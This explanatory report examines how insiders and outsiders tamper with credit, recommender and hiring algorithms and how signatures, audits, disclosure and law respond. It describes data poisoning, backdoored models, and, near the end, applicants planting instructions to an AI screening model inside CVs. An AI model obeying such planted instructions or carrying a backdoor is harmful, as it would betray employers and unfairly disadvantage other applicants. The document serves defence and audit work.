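With many coins, the attacker can concentrate on the one that matters. If the record contains 100 tosses each of 100 different coins, a 1% share is enough to rewrite one coin's entire history. The formula then gives √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which means no useful protection. A lender's small groups are vulnerable in much the same way. The lender might also find it hard to defend randomness to a refused applicant, since borderline decisions would depend partly on chance.

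Jagielski and colleagues prove a related limit for subpopulation poisoning that applies to methods that assess each group using only its own records. If *n* records are divided among *k* groups, an attacker can add at most *n*/*k* records and make any such method's result more likely than not to differ from its result on clean data. For 10,000 loans in 200 groups, that is at most 50 added records.

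Suppose, as an extreme case, that one group has 50 genuine loans that all defaulted, and the broker adds 50 forged records of repaid loans. The archive would look exactly the same if the repayments were genuine and the defaults forged, so no program could tell from the archive alone which half to believe.

Real models don't always treat groups separately. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two false records for every genuine one. Their proof also covers only automatic defences. A lender could test its model on loans that staff had checked by hand, but a random sample of 1,000 would include only about five from the small group.

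## Access controls, records of origin, audits and law

A program with access only to the archive may be unable to tell the broker's forged repayments from genuine ones. The lender can still record who changed each loan, label and setting, limit who can make changes, and compare records with outside documents. These measures don't depend on false records looking odd, so they can work even when the forgeries are as plausible as the broker's 34.

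### Hashes, signatures and change logs

A hash stops matching when a file changes, so it can show that somebody altered the data, but not who did. A digital signature also identifies the signer, because only the holder of the private key can produce it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, combines the two. The organisation signs the original data, and anyone who later revises it signs the revision. Each change goes into a log that accepts only additions. Before every training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, staff should stop the training and audit the whole database.

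One common way to build such a log is to chain the hashes. If *cᵢ* is the *i*-th change and *H* is the hash function, the log stores

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *cᵢ*).

Each hash depends on the one before it, so secretly rewriting change 40 alters hash 40 and every later one. Anybody who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

With such a log, the collections clerk who relabels five defaults has to sign each change. The log doesn't prevent the relabeling, but an investigator can see that one person made all five changes in the same week for the same small group. The clerk could claim that somebody stole the key, so the lender also has to withdraw keys and passwords promptly. The engineer who erased 89 terabytes of a Beijing company's files got in with an old password that still worked.

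The NSA and its partners write that a signed log helps to ensure that no single entity can manipulate data undetected, but this depends on who holds the keys. An administrator who controls the log and everyone's keys could rewrite an earlier entry, then recompute the hashes and re-sign everything after it. The latest hash therefore needs to be stored somewhere the administrator can't reach, such as with an outside auditor.

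Finished models can be signed too. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of files and their hashes. The list can include the model's parameters, settings and datasets, and a change to any listed file makes the signature check fail. NVIDIA reports that it signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue this way.

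The signature protects only what is on the list. Raising the lender's threshold from 12% to 21% invalidates the signature if the threshold is in a listed settings file, but not if it is in a separate, unlisted table of business rules. The format also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves, so a valid signature means little unless the lender knows whose key produced it.

### What a signature cannot show

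A signature protects data only from the moment of signing. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, notes that signatures help against someone who later hides malicious code in a model's less important layers. But if a contractor plants a backdoor before signing, the corrupt model will have a valid signature. Likewise, if a clerk enters the broker's forged loans and signs them, every later check will confirm that nobody has tampered with them since.

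Content credentials are signed notes about a file's origin and edits. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that, although these notes help to establish where a file came from, they do not by themselves show whether its content is "true".

Signatures on models reveal even less about the training data. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add details of data sources to their signing format. Sharif has proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force an unbroken chain of signatures from the training data to each output, but this is not an agreed standard. Such a chain would let an auditor trace a loan decision back to the records behind it, but it would not stop someone from entering false records in the first place.

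It helps to sign data closer to the event it describes. C2PA sees value in signatures that trace back to the sensor that took a measurement. The nearest equivalent in lending would be a repayment record signed by the borrower's bank, which the broker's clerk could not forge. Labels that depend on judgment, such as whether a late loan counts as a default, have no equivalent signature.

The NSA and its partners also urge buyers to ask data and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but a supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having checked.

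Another piece of the agencies' advice works poorly against interested parties. They write that slow changes in a system's performance probably come from ordinary changes in the world, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attacker. A data supplier who skews a few files each month would cause a slow change that looks ordinary. A signed log is more useful here, because an investigator can use it to check whose files moved the average.

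### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means nobody can make an important change alone. At the lender, credit managers would choose the target variable and write down why. The collections department would assign labels but have no access to application forms, and the data scientists would train on a signed copy of the data they couldn't edit. A separate team would test the model, and someone else would deploy it. Staff whose bonuses depend on lending volume would have no vote on the threshold.

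Requiring two people to approve each change makes bribery harder. Suppose one employee in ten would take the broker's money. If the two people are chosen independently, both would agree only one time in a hundred, and anyone who refuses becomes a possible witness. This estimate doesn't hold if a corrupt manager chooses both people, or if the second approves hundreds of changes a week without reading them. A small lender that buys everything from one vendor can at least have someone other than the vendor do the testing.

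Vendors and annotators also need conflict-of-interest rules. A vendor should declare any payment from someone who gains by the algorithm's decisions. Practice Fusion did not declare such a payment to the doctors who used its software. If the interest is large, somebody else should do the work, because declaring a payment doesn't remove its influence. Vendors should also keep the datasets, random seeds and model versions they tried and rejected, because a final choice made to benefit an interested party can look the same as an honest one.

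Assigning applications to annotators at random prevents much of the collusion, because an annotator who can't choose tasks will seldom get a friend's application. Hiding applicants' names also helps, although a friend can still describe the business in a way the annotator will recognise.

### Tests with independent evidence

Loan records set aside from the archive for testing may contain the same forgeries, so an independent tester needs records that the people who built the archive never controlled.

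Even good test data may not reveal the broker's scheme quickly. The poisoned model predicts that 11.9% of the group will default, but the true rate is 20%. Among 100 genuine loans from the group, the tester should expect about 20 defaults instead of the 12 the model predicts. Chance typically moves that count by about four in either direction, so 100 loans are barely enough to raise a strong suspicion, and the lender's archive has only 50.

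Checking whether the loans exist takes much less work. An auditor could ask the bank that pays out the lender's money whether it paid out particular loans, and it would have made no payment for the forged ones. If the auditor checks five of the group's 84 loans at random, the chance of finding at least one forgery is 93%. Checking 100 loans at random from the whole archive of 10,034 gives a chance of only 29%.

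The auditor therefore has to know where to look. One way to find out is to run the old and new models on the same applications and list the groups whose decisions changed. The list would include the broker's group because its score fell from 20% to below the threshold. This comparison is possible only if the lender kept the old model.

Tracing records finds nothing if the interested party changed the target variable, because the loans are real and correctly labeled. To detect that change, the tester has to choose the outcome independently, for example by checking a model that predicts default within six months against defaults within 24 months. Testing cannot rule out a backdoor designed to be undetectable.

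### If the owner is corrupt

Most of these safeguards depend on the owner's goodwill. Directors who privately tune their lender's model to approve customers of their own car dealership can appoint both of the people who approve changes, pick the test data and sign the skewed model with the company's real key. The model would then pass every internal check. Transparency International's *Algorithms in public administration* warns that a system designed to favour certain outcomes can serve corrupt actors while appearing neutral.

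When the owner's directors are the ones tampering with the algorithm, the safeguards that still work are those controlled by outsiders. If an auditor or regulator holds the latest hash of the change log, the directors can't rewrite the log's history afterwards, though they can still keep a change out of it to begin with. An outside tester can still identify the customers the algorithm favours, given independent data and a legal right to inspect the model. Who appoints and pays the tester matters, because a tester who wants the directors' business next year also has a conflict of interest. Rules on vendors' conflicts of interest do little here, because the owner would have to enforce them.

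The data scientists who carried out the order know most about it, so whistleblower protection may matter more against a corrupt owner than any technical control. An internal hotline that reports to the directors is no use against such an owner. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who report breaches of many EU laws to an outside authority, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue over false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers. The False Claims Act could cover an insurer's false Medicare diagnoses, but not a private lender's favours to a dealership.

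### The dispute over disclosure

Publishing information about an algorithm, as Nichols proposes, lets people outside the organisation check it too. Publication would have made it harder for the broker's six-month target to go unnoticed, because investors and rival brokers could have asked why the lender had stopped counting later defaults.

The usual objection is that people will use the information to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that whether disclosure helps anyone game a system depends on what the owner discloses. On their analysis, the objection holds for a particular fact only under these conditions:

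1. Applicants can exploit the fact by changing something about themselves or their data.
2. The change costs less than the better decision is worth, allowing for the chance that it won't work.
3. Applicants can work out and coordinate all the changes that a complicated model would require.
4. They would not have guessed the fact anyway.
5. The change neither makes them more deserving nor corrects a mistake by the model.

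Knowing the target variable normally doesn't help people game a decision algorithm. An applicant who learns that a lender predicts default within 24 months can't make the model predict something else, so Cofone and Strandburg conclude that owners should generally disclose the target variable. Owners can often name the model's inputs without giving their weights, and name the sources of the training data when privacy prevents them from releasing the records. Canadian banks' mortgage criteria are public, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming of them, because income, employment and liquid assets are hard to fake.

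This reasoning assumes that the people being scored do not help record the data. Insurers in Medicare Advantage submit their own members' diagnoses, so knowing what each diagnosis is worth helps them directly. Retraining creates another exception. A broker who knows about the 24-month limit could lend struggling clients enough money to keep paying until month 25, and their loans would enter the archive as repaid. That would be expensive, and a broker who deals with the lender every day could probably guess the limit anyway. The risk justifies watching brokers but is a weak reason to hide the target from everyone else.

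Cofone and Strandburg point out that an algorithm's owner may exaggerate the threat of gaming to hide bias or careless design. The threat is often partly real, because weak measures are both the easiest to game and the most embarrassing to reveal.

Trade secrecy is another obstacle to audits. Transparency International describes a California defendant who received a life sentence without parole based on the output of DNA analysis software. The vendor refused to let an expert witness review the source code, and the court upheld its claim of trade secrecy. Letting a regulator or court expert inspect the code confidentially would avoid most of the risk that others would game or copy it, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

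Disclosure also exposes some kinds of tampering better than others. Readers of a published rule could spot an exception for one group, but publishing the lender's target, inputs and code would not reveal 34 forged loans.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment and employment. Article 10 requires providers to manage the collection, origin, labelling and cleaning of their data. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use or on the market under their own name. Providers must also state what they assume the data measures, so the law at least partly covers their choice of target variable. A provider that predicts health costs as a stand-in for health needs would have to put that assumption in writing. The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible for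 the system's purpose, a standard that allows for honest mistakes.

Article 15(5) requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs or performance. The requirement therefore covers the broker's forgery, even though the forgery leaves the model's measured accuracy intact or improves it. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, notes that the defences need only be appropriate to the risks and circumstances. The article does not specify how many poisoned records a lender's model should withstand.

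Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis written partly to help with these standards, draws on machine-learning research to examine why the article is difficult to put into practice.

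The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, cites delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Without a published cybersecurity standard, each provider has to judge for itself what is appropriate.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, including credit and employment tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not bind a lender's stand-alone credit model until December 2027.

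A change in European Union law could also help auditors. The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its model could therefore check, under strict safeguards, whether poisoned data has worsened the treatment of a minority.

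It also explicitly links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Much would depend on how thoroughly that declaration deals with training data, since a product can be well protected against hackers and still be trained on forged loans.

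The AI Act requires providers to protect their systems against poisoning, but it does not make poisoning a crime. Any case against a broker who corrupts a lender's archive must therefore rely on other laws.

### Bribery, fraud and computer misuse

Bribery law fits best when somebody pays an insider. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 covers private business as well as government, and applies when the person taking the money is expected to act impartially, in good faith or from a position of trust. It would almost certainly cover a clerk who relabels defaults for the broker, and probably a freelance annotator.

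The United States has no single federal offence for bribing a private employee. Prosecutors rely on state laws and narrower federal statutes, such as the kickback law for federal health programmes that they used against Practice Fusion. Nichols cites research on how laxly the country treats commercial bribery. His claim that existing mechanisms cannot protect algorithms is too broad, given the Practice Fusion case, but it is stronger where nobody pays a bribe.

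Fraud law covers lies told for gain, but it was long unclear whether a machine could be deceived. England's Fraud Act 2006 settles this by treating a statement submitted to a computer system as a representation even if no person reads it. The Act also covers people who dishonestly abuse a position in which they should protect someone else's finances, including to benefit a friend. US federal law is narrower on abuse of position. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited "honest services" fraud to bribes and kickbacks, so that offense does not cover a data scientist who secretly owns a share of a brokerage and tunes a model to help it. Other fraud charges would require a scheme to obtain money or property by deception.

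Computer misuse laws were written mainly to deal with intruders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not exceeded his authorised access, whatever his motive, because he was allowed to use the database. The ruling doesn't protect an insider who alters labels, since the officer only read the data and a separate part of the statute covers damage to data. But an insider with editing rights has an obvious defence, which is that he was authorised to make changes. The English High Court took a narrower view of permission in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), holding that an owner's implied consent to receive emails does not cover a flood of them sent to disrupt the system. Prosecutors might apply the same reasoning to mass false reports meant to corrupt a spam filter.

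The table applies these offences to conduct described earlier. The results would vary by country and with the evidence of intent.

| Conduct | Offence most likely to apply | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The broker pays a clerk to relabel defaults | Bribery and fraud | Tracing the payment |
| The broker supplies forged loan records | Fraud | Proving that the broker knew they were false |
| An outsider uses a stolen password to raise the threshold | Computer misuse | Identifying the person |
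| An employee uses a valid login to help a friend for nothing | Fraud by abuse of position, in England | No bribe, and the employee had permission to use the system |
| The broker secretly pays people to borrow and repay | Possibly fraud, through concealment | Every record is true |
| A credit manager chooses a target that happens to suit the broker | Usually none | The manager had authority, and nobody paid |
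| Directors tell investors that a skewed model screens for risk | Fraud on the investors | Showing that the statement was false, not just vague |

Fraud law can apply to the dealership's directors, whom Article 15(5) does not cover, because liability for fraud depends on whether they deceived the investors, regardless of their access to the model.

Protesters are another uncertain case. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a newspaper article on data poisoning, raises the question of whether artists who alter their pictures in self-defence could be liable if a model trained on those pictures harms somebody else. An artist who publishes altered pictures on a personal website has not broken into any system and may have made no promise to the company that copies them. Someone who sold the same pictures to that company as clean training data would be much easier to accuse of fraud.

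## Which stages of development are most exposed

A lender can't guard every stage equally, so it has to decide where it most needs signatures, second approvals and outside tests. Five questions show how exposed a stage is:

1. How many parties can reach it?
2. What does a change cost them?
3. How many decisions does one change alter?
4. How long does the change last?
5. How likely is anyone to detect it and trace it to the person responsible?

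A simple formula connects the last four. Suppose a change alters *n* decisions a month for *T* months, and each is worth *v* to the person responsible. Making the change costs *c*, and there is a probability *q* of getting caught and paying a penalty *F*. The expected gain is

*nTv* − *c* − *qF*.

A stage is more exposed if many parties can reach it and expect to gain there.

Suppose the broker earns $400 on each loan, and a clerk asks $5,000 to relabel the group's five defaults. Four extra clients a month then pass for a year, which earns the broker $19,200, or $14,200 after the bribe. If getting caught would cost $100,000, the bribe is profitable only when the chance of getting caught is below 14.2%. Overstating one client's income earns $400, but the broker can blame the client for the false figure. If blaming the client cuts the penalty to $1,000, the lie is profitable at any risk below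 40%, so a good excuse can matter as much as a low chance of detection.

### What practitioners fear and what they have met

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft asked 28 organisations which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and four chose a backdoored model. None chose an attack through the supply chain or software dependencies. Each organisation could pick only one attack, yet the published answers add up to 29, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong.

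The answers are better evidence of what respondents had heard about than of where they were exposed. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may explain the worry about poisoning, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and two banks.

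*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four ordinary security problems such as hijacked computers, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. One poisoning report said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. These annotators had a stake in the model's failure, regardless of its individual decisions. The case is a single anonymous report, but it is the clearest example of insider poisoning in any of these surveys.

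Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. Even in a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, and this sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities. The figure also leaves out attacks that participants never noticed, while mistaken reports would inflate it. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another participant described a malware detector skewed by one very common malware family, which looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

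Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data, a reason given in 14 replies. Keeping outsiders out does not protect the data from employees or hired annotators. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a newer interview study, draws on earlier findings that practitioners know little about these threats because their employers put functionality first. People who don't know what poisoning looks like are also less likely to report it.

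### What organisations let outsiders reach

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access instead of attacks. Outsiders could submit cases to the model in 39.5% of replies, about six times the 6.6% in which they could reach the training data.

Training data can be more exposed than it looks. Among participants who said that outsiders had no access to their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took some of their data from public sources, which outsiders may be able to edit. A tenth of this group took more than three quarters of their data from such sources. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models trained by others, and 88.8% used open-source code. This makes it more surprising that nobody in the 2020 interviews chose the supply chain as the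 main threat.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate what an attacker can do. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. The criticism is fair for many availability attacks, but it applies less to an attacker who wants to affect only one small group, such as the broker, whose 34 forged loans make up 0.34% of the archive.

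The survey lacks some of the information a lender would most want. Its access figures cover only third parties, so they exclude the clerk who edits labels every day. Only 4.8% of participants' companies were in finance or insurance, and the researchers did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers also asked participants to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers spread around 50 and the researchers found them too uninformative to use.

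### How real attackers work

Much research on attacks depends on gradients, which are calculations that show which small change to an input would change a model's output fastest. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used one. They also studied a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, whose attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data.

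A 2021 contest shows why attackers might prefer simple methods. Competitors had to get fraudulent pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, but time probably mattered at least as much to these teams. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort.

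Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker will choose the easiest way to reach a goal. This fits what interested parties have done elsewhere. Practice Fusion's customer, for example, paid for an alert instead of hacking into the software. But the evidence from the incident database, the detector and the contest is about evasion, not poisoning, and the detector's figures leave out any page that fooled it completely. The researchers write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, still cites them for the lack of evidence, so the claim may not have been tested much since.

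### What incident counts measure

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). It had 33 in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, put the number at 57 in August 2026.

The total has more than quadrupled in about five years, but the number of attacks may not have, because the catalogue includes realistic demonstrations by security researchers as well as real attacks (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024). The total also grows when MITRE puts more effort into finding cases. For example, Cunningham (2026) describes a project with industry that added both case studies and new techniques. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence that it has been used, which helps readers exclude techniques that have only worked in research.

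Public counts of incidents leave out some information. According to the security company CrowdStrike, contributors to a MITRE initiative can exchange anonymised data on real incidents. Anonymity may encourage companies to report, but outsiders can't tell from such data which stage of which system failed.

Attackers can exploit machine-learning systems without changing a model's decisions, as one case in the catalogue shows. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) describes unknown attackers who exploited a flaw in Ray, software that spreads machine-learning work across many computers. For seven months they could run their own programs on companies' production machines, which let them steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency. The estimated cost of the hijacked machines and computing time was almost $1 billion. Such access might also let attackers alter models or training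 data, but computing power is easier to turn into money. The two insiders at Chinese technology companies reportedly wanted computing power too.

### Is poisoning hard to carry out?

Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. In the three cases they document (Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal), the attackers created poisoned samples after the system's release and relied on its continuous updates.

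The judgement is sound for an outsider, such as the broker, who faces a closed archive. But clerks, vendors and programmers already have some control over training through their jobs. Anyone can also cheaply publish text that may end up in a language model's training data, even if later training removes some of its effect.

The pattern in the documented cases may also reflect which attacks become known. The expected number of published cases is

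attacks × chance of detection × chance of publication.

Three public cases can't show that continuously updated models attract most of the poisoning, because other attacks may be detected and disclosed less often. Suppose people detect half of the attacks on public services that keep learning, and half of those detected become public. Twelve attacks would then produce three known cases. If companies detect only 5% of insider attacks on closed archives and publish a tenth of those, 100 attacks would produce half a known case on average, and most likely none. These percentages are invented, and the true number of insider attacks could just as well be close to zero.

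Definitions also affect the count. Practice Fusion's paid alert doesn't qualify as poisoning because nobody altered training data, so a company that relied only on lists of poisoning incidents would miss it.

### Rating the stages

None of these surveys rates the stages on all five questions, so the ratings below are an original assessment based on the cases, experiments and surveys described so far. Other analysts could reasonably change several of them. "High" always means more exposed, so an attack that needs few resources rates high for ease, and one that is hard to notice rates high for concealment.

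| Stage | Parties with access | Ease | Decisions altered | Duration | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target variable | Low: a few managers and model builders | Medium: takes influence, but no forgery | High: potentially every score | High: survives retraining | High: the records are true and the tests agree |
| Training records | Low for a closed archive, high for public text | Low for an archive, high for the web | Medium: usually one group or subject | High: the records stay in the data | High: plausible records look genuine |
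| Labels | Medium: clerks, annotators and sometimes users | High: a few changes can move a small group | Medium: usually one group | High: the labels stay in the data | Medium: facts can be checked, but judgments often can't |
| Training code and supplied models | Low: programmers and suppliers | Low: takes skill | High: may affect every customer | Medium to high: may survive further training | High: ordinary tests can miss a backdoor |
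| Testing | Low: the validation team | Medium: a tester only has to ignore a fault | Low: changes no score, but lets other tampering through | Medium: until someone repeats the test | Medium: another team can repeat it |
| Inputs | High: everyone who applies | High: one false entry | Low: usually one case | Low: usually one decision | Medium: documents can expose it |
| Settings and rules | Low: a few administrators | High: one line | High: everyone the rule covers | Medium: until someone restores it | Low if the system logs changes, otherwise medium |
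| Retraining on user feedback | High: anyone with an account | Medium: may take many accounts | Medium: one product or subject | Low to medium: newer data can outweigh it | Medium: sudden bursts are visible, but accounts are hard to trace |

Adding up the ratings would misrepresent the risk. A target variable that only two honest managers can change is safe in practice, no matter how much damage a bad choice would do. Inputs score low on two questions, but thousands of small lies in them can do more harm than one clever backdoor.

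How long the effects of tampering last is among the hardest things to rate. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors planted through shared training fade unless the dishonest members keep taking part regularly. Backdoors in language models, however, have often survived later training on clean data. Investigators can use a method called poison forensics to trace a bad decision back to the records responsible, but only after somebody has noticed the decision.

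### A bank, a recommender and a hiring tool

A bank that trains its loan model on its own records and retrains it once a year is probably most exposed at the labelling stage. Collections staff assign the labels, with some discretion, as part of their ordinary work. Five changed labels that get a small group of applicants approved would keep working for as long as those loans stay in the archive. Outsiders can reach only the application forms, which the bank can check against payslips. A few administrators can change the approval threshold, but doing so leaves approved loans with scores above the limit.

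Which stage is most exposed depends on how the bank works. If it stores no scores with its decisions, a temporary change to the threshold is much harder to find, so settings may be the weaker point. If it requires a second person to confirm each label against the payment ledger, a broker may have more success submitting false applications or arguing for a six-month target.

User feedback is the most exposed stage for a shopping site's recommender that retrains every day on its customers' ratings. Any seller can open accounts, rate a product and see the effect the next day. A seller can therefore try 30 approaches in a month, whereas a clerk tampering with a bank's model has to wait up to a year to see whether one worked.

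The same daily updates limit how long the tampering lasts. Suppose the site trains on ratings from the past 30 days, and a seller needs 100 fake ratings to promote a product. Each fake rating drops out of the data after 30 days, so keeping the product near the top for a year takes about 1,200 of them, and each new batch gives the site another chance to notice. But if the promotion brings in real customers who like the product, their ratings can keep it there after the fake ones are gone. The site's own staff could get the same result by changing a ranking rule, though far fewer people can do that.

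The third system is a language model that an employer buys to screen job applications. The employer doesn't train the model and can't easily find out what data it was trained on. A dishonest vendor could make the model favour certain candidates for every customer, and a training college could publish articles praising its own certificates. But the vendor would risk losing its contract, and the college can't be sure that its articles will have any effect. An applicant can tamper more easily, by writing an instruction to the model in a CV.

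The applications are the most exposed stage. If 200 of 10,000 applicants include an instruction and it works one time in ten, 20 people get interviews they would not otherwise have had. An employment agency could add the same instruction to every client's CV, and changing individual inputs would then have an effect closer to that of a change to a whole group.

If the employer filtered out hidden text and had someone review the model's recommendations, the most exposed stage might instead be the employer's written instructions to the model. Few people can edit them, but one added sentence favouring a particular college would affect all 10,000 applications.
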